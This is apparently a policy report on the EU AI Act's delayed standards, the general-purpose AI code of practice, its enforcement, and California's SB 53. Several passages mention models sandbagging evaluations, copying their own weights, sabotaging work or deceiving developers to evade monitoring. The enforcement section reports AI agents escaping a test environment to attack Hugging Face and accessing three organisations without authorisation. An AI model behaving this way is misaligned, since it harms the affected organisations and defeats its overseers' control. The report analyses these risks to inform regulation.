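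The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. It went through a formal vote after all, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The hiring company can now use it to show that it has the right procedures for testing its software, but not that the software is accurate enough.

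The table shows the latest status of the main standards. Except for the October citation, its information comes from the Danish and Luxembourg accounts of July 2026.

| Requirement | Standard | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
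| Logs (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | In consultation until 20 August |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Consultation over; drafters processing comments |
| Accuracy of language, classification and recommendation systems (Article 15) | ISO/IEC 23282 and ISO/IEC 4213 | In development |
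| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In consultation until 30 July |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |

On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development. More than three years after the first request for standards, no dedicated standard gave providers a presumption of conformity with any of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

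EN 18286 gives a rough idea of when the other standards might be ready. Its enquiry was due to begin within weeks of the October 2025 announcement, so it took a little under a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard, which went out for enquiry in a draft dated May 2026, would be ready in spring 2027. The standards on data and bias would follow in late summer 2027, a few months before the new start date. The drafts on transparency and human oversight were further behind and could easily miss that date.

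### From a readiness test to fixed dates

Under the original Act, the duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years, partly because the standards were late.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties once it had decided that companies had adequate support to comply, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would begin six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made that decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

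The European Parliament and the national governments rejected this mechanism and turned the two final dates into fixed start dates, mainly to make the deadlines predictable. Under the proposal, a company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice of its deadline and could not have known in advance when that notice would come. The mechanism could also have delayed the standards, because companies subject to the duties help write them, and those that wanted more time would have had less reason to finish quickly.

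Fixed dates also have drawbacks. The legislators chose the latest dates that the Commission's proposal would have allowed, so the duties cannot start earlier even if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU changes the law a second time.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, says compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and national governments were slow to set up supervisory authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity. Even if every standard had been ready, a company that needed an outside certifier might not have found one in time.

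European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, opposed the delay, and the EU's data-protection authorities raised concerns in January 2026 about postponing core protections. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk safeguards, although discrimination and privacy law will still apply. Opponents also had a good legal argument, since Article 17 sets out what companies must do when no standard is available. The companies' strongest reply was the cost of designing their own tests for August 2026 and possibly having to redo them when the standards appeared.

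I think a shorter delay for the clearer duties would have been easier to defend. A provider can write technical documentation or keep logs without knowing exactly what level of accuracy is "appropriate".

The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the governments followed on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the duties were originally due to start. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved the money that others had spent preparing for August. The amendment did not make the accuracy duty any clearer, because Article 15 still requires an "appropriate" level.

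### Private committees and fundamental rights

A standard might limit how much more often hiring software may miss qualified women than qualified men. Setting that limit would be a decision about discrimination, because statisticians cannot determine how large a gap is fair just by measuring it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, similarly argued in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) that the standards bodies have to make choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

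Her inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and that the public could not see who was writing rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

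The committee's work is hard to follow from outside. CEN and CENELEC tell participants not to share working documents beyond the bodies involved. Their code of conduct also limits what participants may reveal about who else took part and whom those people work for. Even the seven Commission officials who observe the committee can see on its online platform only which national body appointed an expert.

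The EU's Court of Justice has already dealt with part of this dispute in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which arose from an Irish case about defective building material. The court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so the court could interpret the standard. It also pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting closely and check the result before citing it. The Commission accepts that duty, but says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

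*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began after two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. Standards bodies normally sell these documents. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law.

The Commission reads this ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also says releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On the Commission's reasoning, the public has had a right to see EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but not the discussions that produced it. The Ombudsman pointed out in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that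 the court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission responded to the charge that industry dominates by saying that drafting technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a 2025 survey in which civil-society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because the label "independents" does not identify who pays them, and the number of experts in each group is little indication of who does most of the drafting.

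There is better evidence that other groups have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the risk and quality management standards. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU helps pay for this work through grants that cover standards on all subjects, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. But the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

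The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission held the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several non-binding suggestions. Most of the standards that matter to the hiring company were unfinished then, so the Commission could still act on her advice before experts settled their content.

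## The EU's general-purpose models: a code of practice in place of standards

Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow either, but since July 2025 they have had a code of practice. Its safety and security chapter is the most detailed official text on what a frontier developer should test, fix and report, though it lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

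### Eight duties in two articles

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

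A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public is exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act describes these four duties in only about 120 words. The code expands the two articles into 12 commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert, and ten of them concern safety and security.

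### Documents for customers, authorities and the public

The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which providers can use to meet the first two duties. Annexes to the Act set the minimum contents for each audience. A company building a product on the model needs to know what kinds of input it accepts, how to integrate it and what the licence allows. The AI Office and national authorities can also ask how the provider trained the model, and how much compute and energy that took. The form marks which entries each audience should receive.

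Compute and energy figures are comparable only if companies calculate them the same way. Article 53 therefore lets the Commission set the methods in a delegated act.

The Act requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using the AI Office's template. The template covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a provider had scraped its website heavily, but not which articles the provider used. The summary would also be of limited use for checking biological risk, since it could list a large archive of scientific papers without showing whether the provider had removed the dangerous ones.

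### The Framework comes first

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what a provider should do once its staff suspect, for example, that a new model it is preparing to release could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk across all its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of giving the framework final approval.

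In its Framework, the company must define levels of capability for the biological risk, called systemic risk tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need at each one. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. It must also explain when it will run quick tests during development, for example after a certain amount of training compute. These tests can be automated, and a worrying result should lead to a fuller assessment.

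The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. A large provider can comply by having a board committee oversee that risk and assigning an executive who does not also run research or product development to monitor it. The separation matters because the head of product has an interest in releasing the model on time. The company must also give the people responsible for risk enough money, staff and computing power. The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

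At least once a year after release, the provider must review whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The review must record each departure and the reason for it.

### Identifying and testing the biological risk

Providers must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
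- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests many examples, including discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. Providers decide which of these risks their models pose, but they have no such choice about biological weapons.

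The provider then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For example, a person with little training might use the model to solve problems in the laboratory, or an expert might use it to make a known pathogen more dangerous. The code does not specify how many scenarios the provider must write or how detailed they must be, although the scenarios affect every later step. If the scenario involves an expert, for instance, the provider would learn almost nothing from a test with amateurs about how much the model helps.

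Before testing, the provider gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, for instance from scientific literature, past incidents and interviews with experts. The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept. Examples include written questions, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. An uplift study would be more informative about biological weapons than a virology exam, because much of the difficulty of making them lies in practical work. The code requires neither, but it does require some open-ended testing to find dangers that a fixed set of questions would miss.

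Samwald and colleagues are stricter about the quality of the tests than about which ones to use. Testers must draw out the model's abilities with at least as much skill as the relevant attackers would. If a terrorist group could plausibly fine-tune the model or connect it to laboratory software, a test using only an ordinary chat window would be inadequate. Testers need suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

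Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. A provider can go ahead without them if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty.

A second exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must have no other reason to think the biological risk has materially increased. The older model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full process, or if it was on the market before the code came out and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This spares providers from repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but some reference models may never have had the kind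 of biological assessment the code now requires.

Finally, the provider estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express these estimates in numbers or in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high".

### How much risk is acceptable

A provider may release the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must decide this using risk tiers that it defines itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The provider must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

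Suppose the provider runs an uplift study using a harmless laboratory task. Of 40 novices with only the internet, 12 succeed, and of another 40 who also have the model, 18 succeed. The success rate is 30% without the model and 45% with it, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 6-percentage-point fall to a 36-point rise.

The code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and for the chance that safeguards fail or the model improves after the test. It doesn't specify the size of the margin or the largest acceptable rise. One provider could set its limit at 10 points and hold the model back, while another could set it at 40 and release the same model. Both would have followed the procedure as long as they justified their limits.

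The code's definitions do little to narrow the choice of tiers and margins. Both must be "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This is close to requiring limits that work, but it doesn't specify how to judge whether they do.

The drafters had some reason not to set a numerical limit. They describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a benchmark score they chose in 2025 could have been obsolete within a year. This is a better argument for leaving the choice of test open than for leaving the acceptable level of risk open. Scientists may eventually be able to measure how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack, but how large an increase the public should tolerate is a political question, and under the code the company that wants to sell the model answers it first.

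The AI Office could still reject a provider's limit of 40 points as inadequate, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the Office would have to argue against a detailed justification from a company that knows the model much better.

If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and then repeat the assessment before continuing. It can also delay or restrict the release, or withdraw a model already on the market.

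### Safeguards and security

The code lists eight kinds of safety mitigation as examples but doesn't require any particular one. For the biological risk, the provider could remove dangerous papers from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or use a filter to block harmful answers. It could also limit some biological capabilities to vetted researchers. Whatever combination it chooses must hold up well enough against people trying to defeat it.

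The choice depends heavily on how the provider releases the model. If it publishes the weights, it cannot monitor how people use the copies they download, and those people may be able to train away the model's refusals. Filtering the training data would then matter much more. The code does not ban publishing weights, but the provider must take its release strategy into account and test the safeguards against attacks such as fine-tuning.

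The security rules are the most concrete part of the chapter. The provider sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and a criminal group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group starts with substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the company. "Insiders" includes AI models that try to copy their own weights or sabotage the company's work.

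An appendix lists measures against these attackers. The provider must, for example:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate
- require multi-factor authentication, and review who has access at least every six months
- run background checks on people who could obtain the weights
- isolate models in sandboxes so that they cannot easily copy themselves out

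It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. An engineer could start work from this list, but not from Article 55's requirement for an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

The minimum does not expressly include foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. A provider has to add any other attacker it expects, given what its model can do. Leaving states out would be hard to justify for a model that could materially help with a biological weapon, but the code leaves that judgement to the provider as well.

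These security duties do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. They also end when the provider publishes the model's weights. In both cases, stealing the weights would gain a thief little, because the same or more capable weights can be downloaded.

### The Model Report

The provider writes a Safety and Security Model Report explaining its decision to release the model. It must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may take up to 15 more business days, but it must still supply an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model.

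The biological part of the full report would contain:

- the results of all relevant evaluations, how the provider ran them and how people performed on the same tasks, where applicable
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the risk with safeguards in place, compared with the model's full abilities
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures
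- any available reports by outside evaluators
- why the provider considers the risk acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion

The random examples are a useful check on the provider. A company can report that its model failed 90% of the questions, but a reader who sees the answers may notice that the model refused most of them. Refusing a question does not show that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it.

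The report must also describe how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. The provider may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

The code does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. The Office may receive hundreds of pages on the day of release, so it will usually be assessing the company's decision after the model is out.

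The provider must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. If the provider plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model new laboratory tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

### Reporting deadlines after an incident

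The code turns Article 55's "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
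| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonably likely connection between the model and the incident is enough to require a report. The provider's first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and how the provider has responded. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

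If someone uses the model to produce a toxin that kills one person, the provider has ten days to report the death after learning that its model was probably involved. If someone steals the model's weights, the provider has five days to report the theft, even if the thief never uses them. The shorter deadline makes sense because the authorities might still be able to limit the damage from a theft.

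If the police arrest the man before he harms anyone, the case is probably a "near miss", for which the code sets no separate reporting deadline. But the provider would have to reconsider whether the biological risk was still acceptable. If the arrest seriously undermined the provider's earlier reasoning, the provider would have to update the Model Report, so the AI Office should eventually find out. That could take a long time, because the code only requires the update "within a reasonable amount of time".

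### What the public can read

The provider must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would make safeguards easier to defeat. The provider might therefore disclose that it ran a biological uplift study and added filters, but not the study's success rates or what the filters block.

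The condition makes this duty much weaker than the duty to inform the AI Office. The provider is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and it need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

After releasing a model, the provider must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may choose the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It cannot retaliate against those who follow basic rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. If the provider's own biological testing was poor, these evaluators may be the first people outside the company who can show it.

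### Thirteen drafters and more than 1,000 contributors

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC. More than 1,000 others gave input, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil-society groups.

The safety chapter lists nine chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. This makes its authorship much easier to trace than that of the high-risk standards, although the public still cannot tell from the names how much each company influenced the text.

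The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but before the duties began on 2 August. The high-risk standards were more than a year late by the time the EU postponed the duties that depended on them. One likely reason for the difference is that a few experts drafted the code, whereas European standards need agreement among national bodies.

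Under *Article 56* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission could impose common rules itself if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or was inadequate. It would do so through an implementing act, a binding measure that spells out how to apply a law. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore could not count on having no rules if the code failed. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, judged the code adequate, so the Commission did not need to impose its own rules.

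### Who signed, and who refused

Signing the code makes enforcement more predictable for a provider. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first 26 signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies, including those five and Anthropic. Many of them make smaller models that the safety chapter does not cover. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

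Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in some details. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, for which the code sets a five-day deadline, and Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. But the code is voluntary, and Meta can show that it meets the Act's shorter requirements in another way.

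Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, after calling the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means".

The Act does not define those means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. A company that rejects the code would therefore still have to study it closely. In the biological example, a non-signatory could skip the uplift study and the outside evaluators, but it would need to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were good enough.

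### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had to comply with the duties, but the Commission could not enforce them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for models released after the duties took effect, and will extend to older models a year later.

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk (Gao, 2026). It can also restrict a model or have it taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Gao, 2026; Stan, 2026). The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of about US$20,000 in South Korea.

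The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. He had found the Office very cooperative before then. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models.

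More than 30 providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). One set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models. Another covered copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a training summary. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the powers had been used for the first time but did not name the companies.

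The requests came soon after several AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. The two reports could both be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

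On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The two companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient.

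Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, and a provider could argue that this exclusion covers an agent escaping from a test. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The code also applies throughout a model's life, including before release, but it cannot extend the Act's scope. If the exclusion applies, a signatory could miss the code's five-day deadline for reporting a breach without breaking the law.

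## California: developers write their own rules and must keep them

California's SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but large developers must publish their rules and follow them. The act gives no state agency the power to approve or reject a developer's decision. Under the EU code of practice, each provider also decides how much risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can reject its decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

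### Which developers and which dangers

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets two tiers of duties. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that also passes the $500 million revenue threshold, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each model, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

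The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, that the risk is "foreseeable and material". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
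- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Sixty separate accidents that each killed one person would not count. The act also excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. A model that repeats a textbook's account of a pathogen adds nothing to the catastrophic risk, but one that helps a novice work out why an experiment failed might. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) similarly wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide them through making one.

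There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

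Only the last can occur without anyone being hurt or losing property. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and kept them for a year without causing such harm, the developer would not have to tell California, whereas the EU code would require a report within five days. This was deliberate, since the committee lists limiting incidents to those that cause actual harm among the changes made to meet opposition.

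### The ten subjects of a framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, and the act leaves the important choices on each to the company.

| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
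| 2. Setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The tests and the thresholds |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on the assessments | Which mitigations, and how well they must work |
| 4. Reviewing the assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Who does the review, and which results stop a release |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | How much they do, and with what access |
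| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Which attackers to defend against |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How closely to monitor for them |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| 10. Managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Which internal uses to assess |

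The committee told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On this reading, a company could comply by explaining that it does very little.

Under the sixth subject, the framework must explain how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need a new transparency report. A developer that counts only larger modifications will have to publish fewer reports.

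Even so, the list has some value. Before the act, a company could publish a safety policy that covered released models and left out the ones its staff were using internally. Now it has to write something about internal use, and anyone can see if what it writes lacks detail.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not limit how far a change can weaken the framework.

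### What the public sees when a model comes out

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic version contains:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on using it

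Most of this would fit on an ordinary product page. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

The act requires only summaries, so the additional material may reveal little. If a company's uplift study found that its model raised novices' success rate from 30% to 45%, the company might tell the public only that the model gave novices "some" help and that its safeguards reduced the risk.

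The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the act's requirement that developers justify their redactions, and wanted confidential information exempted from disclosure altogether. With that exemption, readers could not have told a short report from a heavily redacted one. The act requires developers to keep the unredacted version but, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, it has no clause entitling the Attorney General to ask for it.

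### What only the state sees

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and sharing the model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

The confidential summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services cover this period. The act requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which suggests that a developer that does few assessments will have little to send. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these risk assessments, according to the committee.

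The trade associations called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. The concern about theft is reasonable, because a collection of every large developer's worst internal findings would be an attractive target. The act requires the Office to restrict access to staff who specifically need the information.

Developers also send the Office short incident reports, which give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The act doesn't require a report to include all the facts by the 15-day deadline, and the developer can amend it later. This answers the trade associations' argument that a developer might not know all the facts in time. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the Office only has to review developers' reports.

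### False statements and penalties

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A false or misleading statement is excused only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief without good grounds is not a defence.

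A large developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the act
- makes a prohibited statement
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause.

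A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, while the EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3%. The Californian total could be higher if a court found many violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear". For example, if a company skips a promised test and then releases three versions of the model, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or three.

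The trade associations complained that a company could lose $1 million over a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Because the penalty must reflect the severity of the violation, a court would have little reason to impose the maximum for a report that was a day late. A grace period also would not have suited the most serious breaches, since a company that releases a model without first testing it cannot correct that afterward.

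### Whistleblowers

Since the state does not inspect developers, it depends heavily on employees to learn of breaches. The act's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, connects these provisions to the backlash OpenAI faced in May 2024 over agreements it had pressed departing employees to sign.

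If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers must see the disclosures at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally.

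Late amendments took contractors out of the bill. The committee pointed out that this would leave outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. These are some of the people most likely to see a dangerous test result. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

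California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, so "illusion" is too strong. The committee quotes a warning from the governor's expert working group that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Large developers must now follow their frameworks, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports such a breach is reporting illegal conduct. The engineer has much less protection when reporting a real danger that the framework permits.

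### A strict framework and a vague one

The act requires a company to keep its own promises but does not set a minimum level of safety that those promises must meet. Two hypothetical large developers, Alder and Birch, illustrate the effect.

Alder's framework requires two independent teams to run an uplift study of novices' laboratory work before each release. If either team finds that the model raises the novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, Alder will not release it. Birch's framework says that senior staff will assess biological risk using methods they consider suitable and apply mitigations they consider proportionate. It covers the other subjects in the same way.

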